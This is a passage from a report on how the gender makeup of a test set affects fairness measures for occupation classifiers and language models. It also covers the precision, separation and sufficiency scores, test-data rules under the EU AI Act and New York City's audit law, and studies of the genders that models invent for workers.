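Among women, 864.5 nurses and 50 physicians are labeled "nurse" on average, so precision is 864.5 ÷ 914.5, or 94.5%. Among men, it is 67.5 ÷ 77.5, or 87.1%. Subsampling the nurses to 90 of each gender leaves men's precision unchanged but lowers women's to 85.5 ÷ 135.5, or 63.1%, because the same 50 physicians are now counted alongside far fewer nurses.

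Other ways of balancing the nurses give different gaps:

| Test set | Female nurses | Male nurses | Precision, women | Precision, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 910 | 90 | 94.5% | 87.1% | +7.4 points |
| Nurses oversampled | 910 | 910 | 94.5% | 98.6% | −4.0 points |
| Equal cells | 500 | 500 | 90.5% | 97.4% | −6.9 points |
| Nurses subsampled | 90 | 90 | 63.1% | 87.1% | −24.0 points |

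All three balanced versions reverse the sign, and subsampling produces a much larger gap than oversampling. Orgad and Belinkov's results have the same pattern, with a sum of 3.69 after subsampling and 2.59 after oversampling. So even on a balanced test set, the precision gap depends on how many nurses there are for each physician.

Writing precision as odds separates the model's contribution from the test set's. Let $c_g$ be the share of physicians of gender $g$ whom the model labels as nurses. Then

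$$\frac{\text{Precision}_g}{1-\text{Precision}_g} = \frac{\text{TPR}_g}{c_g} \times \frac{\text{nurses}_g}{\text{physicians}_g}.$$

The first factor on the right depends only on the model. It is 9.5 for women and 37.5 for men, because the model is five times as likely to mistake a female physician for a nurse as it is to mistake a male one. The second factor depends only on the test set. In the original data it is 1.82 for women and 0.18 for men, which outweighs the difference in the first factor and gives women the higher precision. In a balanced set the second factor is the same for both, so the model's greater tendency to label women as nurses shows up as lower precision for women.

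Orgad and Belinkov explain the change in much the same way. Labelling many women as nurses is usually correct when the test data has the same skew as the training data, but it lowers precision when the test data doesn't. The negative correlation is therefore not a sign that the classifier is biased against the stereotype.

A skewed test set can also create a precision gap when a model's error rates are the same for men and women. Suppose another model recognises 90% of nurses and mislabels 5% of physicians as nurses, regardless of gender. On the original numbers, its precision is 97.0% for women and 76.4% for men, a gap of almost 21 points. The gap is zero on any of the balanced sets.

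#### A conflicting earlier result

The experiment builds on Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, which tested the same kind of classifier on a subsampled test set. Most of the earlier values agree closely with the subsampled column, but the earlier precision correlation was +0.40, compared with −0.89 in that column, and the earlier sum was 0.015, compared with 3.69.

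The earlier sum implies an average precision gap of 0.05 points, which is hard to believe when the true positive rate gaps averaged more than 8 points. In the same study's results on WinoBias, the pronoun test with 40 occupations and two genders, the precision sums are about one-eightieth of the true positive rate sums for every model. This would happen if the calculation divided correct answers by the size of the whole test set instead of by the number of times the model gave that label. That explanation is a conjecture, but the later values fit the usual definition of precision far better.

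### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Independence requires the model to give women and men the same mix of labels:

$$P(\hat{Y}=r \mid G=g) = P(\hat{Y}=r).$$

Separation requires the same mix of labels for women and men who have the same real profession:

$$P(\hat{Y}=r \mid Y=y,\,G=g) = P(\hat{Y}=r \mid Y=y).$$

Sufficiency starts from the label. Among people to whom the model gives the same label, women and men must have the same mix of real professions:

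$$P(Y=y \mid \hat{Y}=r,\,G=g) = P(Y=y \mid \hat{Y}=r).$$

Separation requires equal true positive rates for women and men, and sufficiency requires equal precision. Both also require the mix of mistakes to be the same for each gender. For example, a model that mislabels 20% of female surgeons as nurses and 20% of male surgeons as physicians has equal true positive rates for surgeons but violates separation.

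To turn each condition into a score, Orgad and Belinkov measured how far each gender's distribution is from the pooled distribution of women and men together, then added up the distances. Their usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. All three scores depend on the pool, and balancing changes the pool.

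#### Independence

The independence score isn't zero for a classifier that makes no mistakes, and neither is the distance that Kher and colleagues used. Such a classifier would have an independence score of about 0.13 on the original data, based on the counts from Eshuijs and colleagues. The RoBERTa classifier's score of 0.14 therefore almost entirely reflects who holds which job.

In a test set balanced within each profession, women and men have the same mix of jobs, so a perfect classifier would score zero. The RoBERTa classifier's score of 0.01 comes from its mistakes, but it is a poor guide to how serious they are. The same classifier's true positive rate gaps averaged more than 8 points. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out, as when a model labels some female surgeons as physicians and a similar number of female physicians as surgeons.

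#### Separation

A pool that is mostly men closely resembles the men and is far from the women. A pool with equal numbers of men and women is about halfway between the two, and its distances from them usually add up to less than in the mostly male pool.

The surgeons in the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues illustrate this if every label other than "surgeon" counts as one category. The bag-of-words classifier recognised 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men. In the original pool, which is 14.6% women, the women's distance is 0.043 and the men's is 0.001. In a balanced pool, the distances are 0.014 and 0.015. The total falls by about a third, from about 0.045 to 0.029, although the classifier has not changed.

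This effect is too small to account for the fall from 2.27 to 0.35. The most skewed profession in Bias in Bios is dietitian, with 7% men. Raising that share to 50% can reduce the profession's total by a factor of at most about 2.6, however much the model's answers differ between women and men. The limit is lower for less skewed professions. But the published score fell by a factor of 6.5 after subsampling and 10 after oversampling. Orgad and Belinkov say only that such measures are sensitive to the composition of the whole dataset. They may have calculated the original score differently, but that is a guess.

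The two balanced versions differ because subsampling leaves fewer people in the larger cells, and chance differences between small samples increase the divergence.

#### Sufficiency

Sufficiency should rise somewhat after subsampling. A classifier trained on skewed data learns how strongly "she" suggests "nurse" in that data, so its labels are about equally reliable for both genders as long as the test data has the same skew. Balancing the test set removes the skew, so the learned association no longer fits and the precision gaps grow.

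But the precision gaps also grew after oversampling, when sufficiency fell to 0.74. Orgad and Belinkov do not explain why sufficiency moved in opposite directions on the two balanced sets. The choice of distance may be responsible. Their paper describes all three scores as Kullback–Leibler divergences, but Orgad and colleagues had earlier used the Wasserstein distance for sufficiency, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Orgad and colleagues switched because the model never gave some labels to people of one gender, which can make the Kullback–Leibler divergence infinite. Their score for the same kind of classifier on a subsampled set was 9.45, close to Orgad and Belinkov's 9.15.

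The oversampled score can't be a Wasserstein distance of the same kind. AllenNLP's *fairness_metrics*, the documentation for a software library that offers both distances, specifies a whole-number code for each profession. If the distance uses these codes as positions, any two professions are at least 1 apart. For each label, the women's and men's distances from the pool must then add up to at least the precision gap, so the total across labels must be at least the sum of the gaps. The subsampled score is above this minimum (9.15 against 3.69), but the oversampled score is below it (0.74 against 2.59).

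Most likely, 9.15 is a Wasserstein distance and 0.74 is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The original score of 1.94 could be either, though it is only just above the Wasserstein minimum of 1.87. If it is a divergence, much of the rise from 1.94 to 9.15 comes from the change of measure. This is conjecture, and only recalculating all three scores with the same measure would settle it. Using the profession codes as positions would also make the score depend on the arbitrary numbering of the professions, because mistaking profession 1 for profession 28 would count 27 times as much as mistaking it for profession 2.

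Sufficiency can still be useful for comparing models on the same test set with the same distance. When Orgad and colleagues kept the test set balanced and also balanced the training data by subsampling, the sufficiency score fell from 9.45 to 1.22, with accuracy unchanged at 86.1%. The sum of the true positive rate gaps fell less, from 2.39 to 1.60. Balanced training evidently made the predicted labels much more equally reliable for women and men but left much of the gap in true positive rates.

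### The case for a balanced test set

Orgad and Belinkov conclude that a dataset for measuring bias "should be as unbiased as possible", and that balanced test sets are therefore preferable. Reporting only one measure on a skewed set could misrepresent the model, which they consider a practical danger. All but two of the 36 papers they reviewed on reducing gender bias used at most three measures of how gender affects a model's performance on a task.

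A mathematical argument also supports their position. AllenNLP warns that no classifier can satisfy any two of independence, separation and sufficiency at once, except in degenerate cases. A test set balanced within each profession is one of the exceptions, because gender is then unrelated to a person's real profession. On such a set, a classifier that satisfies separation also satisfies the other two conditions. A model that treats women and men alike can therefore score zero on all nine measures, apart from chance variation, even if it makes mistakes. It can't do this on skewed data, as the 21-point precision gap showed.

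The measures that most need a balanced test set also depend on the balancing method. The precision sum was 3.69 with subsampling and 2.59 with oversampling, and there is no reason to call either the true value. The gap in true positive rate has a stable value but doesn't require a balanced set.

A precision gap measured on skewed data can still be accurate for pools with the same skew. In the nursing example, the 94.5% precision for women is what a recruiter would find in a pool with those proportions, while the 63.1% applies to a pool with as many male nurses as female ones. But the difference between 94.5% and 87.1% is not evidence that the model handles women better.

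A builder can avoid choosing between the two by publishing a confusion table for each gender, which lists how many people in each actual profession received each label. With 28 professions, each table has 784 numbers. Readers can then reweight the cells to calculate all nine measures for the original mix, a balanced one or one they choose.

### Which measures to report

The gap in true positive rate should come first, because it barely depends on the gender mix of the test set and has a clear meaning for the people affected. Orgad and Belinkov suggest that someone filtering job applications might tolerate a gap in false positive rate more readily. But if a wrong label is itself harmful, the false positive rate matters as much.

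Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, follow earlier work in summarising the gaps across professions by their root mean square, which gives more weight to large gaps than a sum does. Gaps of 10 and 10 points have the same sum as gaps of 20 and zero, but the root mean square is 10 in the first case and 14 in the second. The root mean square is the better choice because one badly served profession usually matters more than several slight differences.

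The correlation with women's share shows whether gaps follow the existing imbalance, but not how large they are. Halving every gap would leave the correlation unchanged. It also depends on where the shares come from. When Orgad and colleagues replaced the shares in the training data with US workforce figures, the relationship between this correlation and the amount of gender information inside their models disappeared. They concluded that correlation measures are less reliable than sums.

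*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) found that, in samples of Bias in Bios, the apparent bias in several occupations varied with the measure, as did the effect of removing explicit signs of gender. It recommends using several measures. These should cover different kinds of error, because multiple summaries of the same true positive rates would add little information.

| Measure | Effect of balancing the test set | Whether to report it |
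|---|---|---|
| True positive rate gap in each profession | None, apart from chance | Always, with both rates and a margin of error |
| Root mean square or sum of those gaps | None, apart from chance, though subsampling adds noise | Yes, beside the score an unbiased model would get on the same cell counts |
| Correlation of those gaps with women's share | Very small | As an extra, naming the source of the shares |
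| False positive rate gap | Usually small, but larger when a similar profession is very skewed | Yes, if a wrong label does harm |
| Precision gap | Large, and the sign can change | Only with the mix of professions and genders stated |
| Correlation of precision gaps with women's share | Reverses | No, because its sign is too easy to misread |
| Independence | Falls close to zero | Not as evidence of mistakes on skewed data, and never alone |
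| Separation | Falls | For comparing models on the same test set |
| Sufficiency | Can rise or fall | For comparing models on the same test set, naming the distance used |
| Confusion table for each gender | Counts change, but the rates within each cell don't, apart from chance | Always, so that readers can recalculate the rest |

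## When equal numbers are the wrong choice

A hospital group might use a classifier to sort candidates' web pages by profession and want to know how many pages it will label correctly. A test set in which half the nurses are men gives the wrong figure, because women are 87% of nurses in the US workforce. An evaluator can correct the figure without building a second test set.

### Predicting accuracy in use

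Accuracy in use depends on the accuracy in each cell and on the mix of people in the pool. If $q_{g,y}$ is the share of the pool who have gender $g$ and profession $y$, then

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{use}} = \sum_{y}\sum_{g} q_{g,y}\,\text{TPR}_{g,y}.$$

Suppose the pool has 700 nurses and 300 surgeons, with the same shares of women as the US workforce. The rates for surgeons below are those of De-Arteaga and colleagues' simplest classifier, and the rates for nurses are invented:

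| Cell | True positive rate | People in the pool | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 95% | 611 | 580 |
| Male nurses | 75% | 89 | 67 |
| Female surgeons | 54.5% | 78 | 43 |
| Male surgeons | 71% | 222 | 158 |

The classifier would label about 85% of this pool correctly, whereas a plain average of the four cells gives 74%. A little over 4 points of the difference arise because the pool has more nurses than surgeons, and the rest because most of the nurses are women and most of the surgeons are men.

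The evaluator needs to know only roughly what share of the pool is women. For surgeons alone, accuracy falls only from 68.6% to 66.7% when the share of women rises from 14.6%, as in the Bias in Bios test data, to 25.9%, as in the US workforce.

Equal numbers do cost some precision. Let $\pi$ be women's share of a profession in the pool, and suppose the model recognises women and men about equally often. A balanced set of $n$ people then predicts accuracy in use as precisely as a random sample of

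$$\frac{n}{2\left[\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2\right]}$$

people from the pool. For 1,000 US nurses that is 642. In the other direction, a random sample of $n$ people measures the gender gap only as precisely as a balanced set of $4\pi(1-\pi)n$, which for 1,000 nurses is 443. Someone who needs both figures and can afford only one test set will usually do better with equal numbers.

The calculation assumes that the people in each cell of the test resemble those in the same cell of the pool. If a classifier does badly on surgeons who mostly teach, and the pool has fewer of them than the test, correcting the gender mix won't correct the prediction. The pool may also include people whose profession isn't on the classifier's list, and the classifier will get all of them wrong. A random sample from the pool avoids both problems. It is the better choice when average accuracy is all that matters, or when the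 pool's makeup is unknown but the evaluator can sample from it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of test data

The EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use in Annex III, so companies that sell hiring tools will have to follow the Act's rules on test data. The start date for Annex III systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, mentions delays to the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

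The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. Providers must check the data for gaps and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not require equal numbers or workforce proportions.

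A strict reader could take "representative" to mean that the test set should have the same proportions as the people the tool will assess. The Act's definition of testing data, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, gives this reading some support, because such data is meant to confirm a system's "expected performance". On that reading, a set with as many male nurses as female ones would not be representative.

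But a proportional sample with ten male nurses can't confirm how the tool performs on men. *Recital 67*, an explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for specific attention to reducing bias in data sets and warns that historical data can contain biases. "Sufficiently" also suggests that a data set needs enough people from each group, not the exact proportions of the population. This seems the better reading, though no regulator has yet had to apply the requirement to a hiring tool.

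A builder doesn't have to choose between the two readings, because Article 10 allows a combination of data sets to meet the requirements. For example, the builder could take a random sample of the people the tool will assess and add examples of the rarer gender. With US proportions, a sample of 1,000 nurses would include about 127 men. Adding 226 more would bring the total to 353 men, enough to detect a difference between true positive rates of 70% and 60%. If the builder marks the added men, an evaluator can calculate expected performance from the original sample and the gender gap from the combined set.

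A gender-balanced test set can still be unsuitable in other ways. Article 10 also requires data to take account of the place and setting in which the system will operate. For example, English web biographies are a poor test of a tool that reads German CVs, even if they describe equal numbers of women and men.

Two European standards should give more exact guidance, but both were still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). One covers bias. The other will define how to measure representativeness in both test and training data, according to its abstract in DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*.

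### Historical and test data in New York City

Bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144 normally use data from real applicants. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool if its last bias audit is more than a year old. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and ethnic group, then divides it by the highest group's rate. The result is called the impact ratio, and it is 1 for a group with the highest rate.

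New York City's rule on bias audits of automated employment tools defines historical data as data from employers' actual use of a tool, and test data as any other data used in an audit (AGORA's copy of the rule, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023), an employer using a tool for the first time may rely on test data or on other employers' historical data. The law firm Seyfarth says that an audit based on test data must include an explanation of why historical data weren't used and how the auditor generated and obtained the test data. A balanced set can therefore count as test data, but the employer needs a reason for using it instead of historical data.

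Historical data and test data can give very different impact ratios for the same tool. Suppose a tool advances 50% of applicants for nursing jobs and 20% of applicants for surgical jobs, regardless of gender. In the historical data, 900 women and 100 men applied for the nursing jobs, and 150 women and 850 men applied for the surgical jobs. If the auditor pools the two jobs, the tool has selected 45.7% of the women and 23.2% of the men, so men's impact ratio is 0.51. On test data balanced within each profession, the ratio would be 1.

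Both ratios are accurate. The first describes what happened to the women and men who applied, and the second describes how the tool treats women and men who want the same job. An auditor with historical data can get the second by calculating a ratio for each job separately, if enough people of each gender applied for each one.

The rule lets an auditor leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, JD Supra reports, though the auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's numbers. Women were only 0.7% of US drywall installers in 2019, so an audit of a tool for hiring installers could omit them from its impact ratios, even though they most need the check. Here, test data with equal numbers would clearly be better than historical data.

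Neither kind of audit, nor a résumé test with swapped names, shows whether the tool was right about anyone. The rule also doesn't guarantee that employers follow it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025.

### When the model invents the worker's gender

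A language model asked for a story about a carpenter will usually make up the carpenter's gender. As in the translation test from Basque, no choice is correct, so the evaluator can only count how often the model chooses a woman and compare that share with a reference value, which could be women's share of the workforce or parity (half women and half men). Or the evaluator could want the model not to assume a gender.

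*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed these choices through the training of OLMo 3. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. The base model has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check.

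The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter version and 15 occupations, from carpenter and mechanic to nurse and secretary. At each stage they requested stories about a worker with a university education and one without, at four settings for output randomness. They collected 20 stories for each combination, or 9,600 in total. A second language model then classified the main character's gender. On separate stories where the prompt had specified the gender, its answer matched the prompt 90.5% of the time.

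Each later stage had higher odds of a female character than the base model. Odds are the number of women for every man, so an odds ratio of 3.14 doesn't mean 3.14 times as many women. The last three columns below apply the published ratios to an invented case, a base model that makes 20% of its software developers women, which is also their share of the US workforce:

| Stage | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Women among invented developers | Distance from workforce | Distance from parity |
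|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 20% | 0 points | 30 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 (1.72–3.11) | 37% | 17 points | 13 points |
| Preference optimisation | 2.77 (1.65–4.65) | 41% | 21 points | 9 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 (2.14–4.62) | 44% | 24 points | 6 points |

Training after the base stage made the model worse if the standard is the workforce, which the base model matched exactly, but better if the standard is parity, because it removed most of a large imbalance. If the model shouldn't assume a gender, all four versions fail equally. The workforce and parity standards don't always conflict. If the base model made 87% of its nurses women, the same final odds ratio would raise that share to 96%, which is further from both the workforce and parity.

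OLMo 3 portrayed women more often than their share of the US workforce in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and the excess grew at each stage. The order of the occupations was still stereotypical. Across all stages, the odds of a nurse being portrayed as female were 7.4 times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were 0.006 times the odds for an artist.

The evidence that the odds rose after the base stage is strong, but the rises between later stages are less certain because the intervals overlap so much. The base model can't follow instructions, so it received a differently worded prompt, which may explain part of the first jump. The workforce figures are also approximate, because Gadhia and colleagues had to compare entrepreneurs with "Managers, all other" and teachers with everyone in education, training and libraries. They say the figures are a reference point,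 not a target.

Chen and colleagues found much the same pattern in ten other models, none newer than Gemini 2.0. Women typically made up 65% to 80% or more of each model's characters. They were at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men reached that share in only five. Yet ranking the occupations by their share of women gave much the same order as people's stereotypes. An evaluator can therefore correctly find that the same model is biased towards women in their share of characters and towards old stereotypes in the ranking of occupations.

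Chen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning and human feedback caused the surplus of women, because GPT-2 XL, an older model without such training, made 82% of its characters men. But GPT-2 XL differs from the newer models in many other ways. A cleaner comparison, using OLMo 3, supports only part of their explanation. Later training did increase the share of women, but the base model already portrayed a larger share of women than the workforce has in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered. The fine-tuning data don't explain the increase, because female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men.

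Neither study can show how often a model would leave gender open if the prompt didn't request a name or gender. Gadhia and colleagues asked for missing details "(for example: name, gender, ethnicity)", and Chen and colleagues asked for the character's full name.

#### Choosing a yardstick

The workforce's gender ratio is a sensible standard when the output is supposed to represent a real population, as when a company generates artificial job applicants to test its software. The evaluator then has to specify which country's workforce to use. Equal numbers are easier to defend for fiction or textbook examples, because a story about a surgeon doesn't imply anything about how many surgeons are men.

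When the text is about a real person whose gender is unknown, the model shouldn't guess. Suppose it has to translate sentences about real software developers, 20% of whom are women. If it follows the stereotype and always writes "he", it is wrong about every woman, or 20% of the developers. If it picks pronouns at random in workforce proportions, the totals are right, but it is wrong about 32% of the individuals (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). If it picks "he" and "she" equally often, it is wrong about half.

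In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point to a better solution for translation, which is to offer both gendered versions of an ambiguous sentence and let the user choose. For example, the Turkish "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor".

### When treating groups identically is a mistake

Wang and colleagues argue that a fair model sometimes has to treat groups differently. For example, a model asked whether a group is overrepresented among nurses should answer yes for women and no for men. They call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. By their count, 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models were built on the idea that any difference in treatment is a bias. The count excludes pronoun tests such as WinoBias.

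Their own benchmarks are eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the correct answer is one group, and in the other half it is that the groups are alike. One set asks which group was overrepresented in an occupation in 2020. Another asks whether an occupation needs to make a greater effort to recruit from some group. A model that always answered "neither group" would get half of each set wrong, but it would get a perfect score on a test that only had questions where the groups are alike.

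Wang and colleagues report two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness checks that the model isn't simply picking groups everywhere:

$$\text{contextual awareness} = \frac{\text{correct picks}}{\text{correct picks} + \text{picks where the groups are alike}}.$$

With 700 correct picks and 300 unwarranted ones, a model would score 0.7 on both.

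In late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on two older fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. When the researchers added instructions to be unbiased, like those developers use to reduce stereotyping, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might now answer that neither gender was. This is good evidence that a developer who tests only for equal treatment can make a model less truthful.

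The evidence is weaker for the questions about values. Under the marking scheme for the recruitment questions, an underrepresented group warrants greater effort. Someone who opposes affirmative action would consider the model's answer of "no additional effort" a reasonable opinion, not a failure to notice a difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people can dispute these values, and advise against averaging scores across the eight sets. They also found that prompts encouraging models to differentiate raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so the models made more distinctions where none was warranted.

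In another reply, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept the low scores but dispute the cause. They argue that models can recognise the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, first decide whether a case called for equal or different treatment and then answer the question. On the four benchmarks about values, this method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

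Asking whether a case calls for different treatment may itself make models more likely to answer yes. Zhang and colleagues partly controlled for this with a prompt that only defined the two principles, and that prompt nearly always did worse. But the two-step method didn't remove the shortcut entirely. Some models now applied it in the first step, and correcting that step didn't always improve the final answer. The experiment also left out the factual questions, so it can't explain why a model would answer that women aren't overrepresented in an occupation where they are.

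The argument is weaker for occupation classification than it may seem. A model can treat women and men differently and still have no gap in true positive rate. Only tests that swap "he" and "she" and expect the same answer require identical treatment. That requirement is right for questions about what one particular person does for a living, but wrong for questions about women and men in general. Anyone building a test set to cover both should write separate sets of questions and report their scores separately.

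### Which composition suits which purpose

| Purpose | Composition of the test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Compare accuracy on women and men in the same profession | Equal numbers if collecting new examples; otherwise every labelled example | Both true positive rates and the gap, with a margin of error |
| Predict accuracy for a pool with a known mix | Enough people in every cell, in any proportions | Cell accuracies weighted by the pool's shares |
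| Predict accuracy for a pool with an unknown mix | A random sample from the pool | Overall accuracy |
| Prepare for the EU AI Act | A random sample of the people the tool will assess, plus marked extra examples of the rarer gender | Expected performance from the sample and the gap from everyone |
| Audit a hiring tool in New York City | Historical data, or test data with a stated reason | Selection rates and impact ratios, also separately for each job |
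| Study the gender a model invents | Prompts that don't mention gender, the same number for each occupation | Shares of women, men and unstated gender, with the yardstick named |
| Check translations or summaries about people of unknown gender | Texts that give no gender | How often the model adds one |
| Check whether a model recognises real group differences | As many questions where the groups differ as where they don't | Difference awareness and contextual awareness, separately for facts and values |
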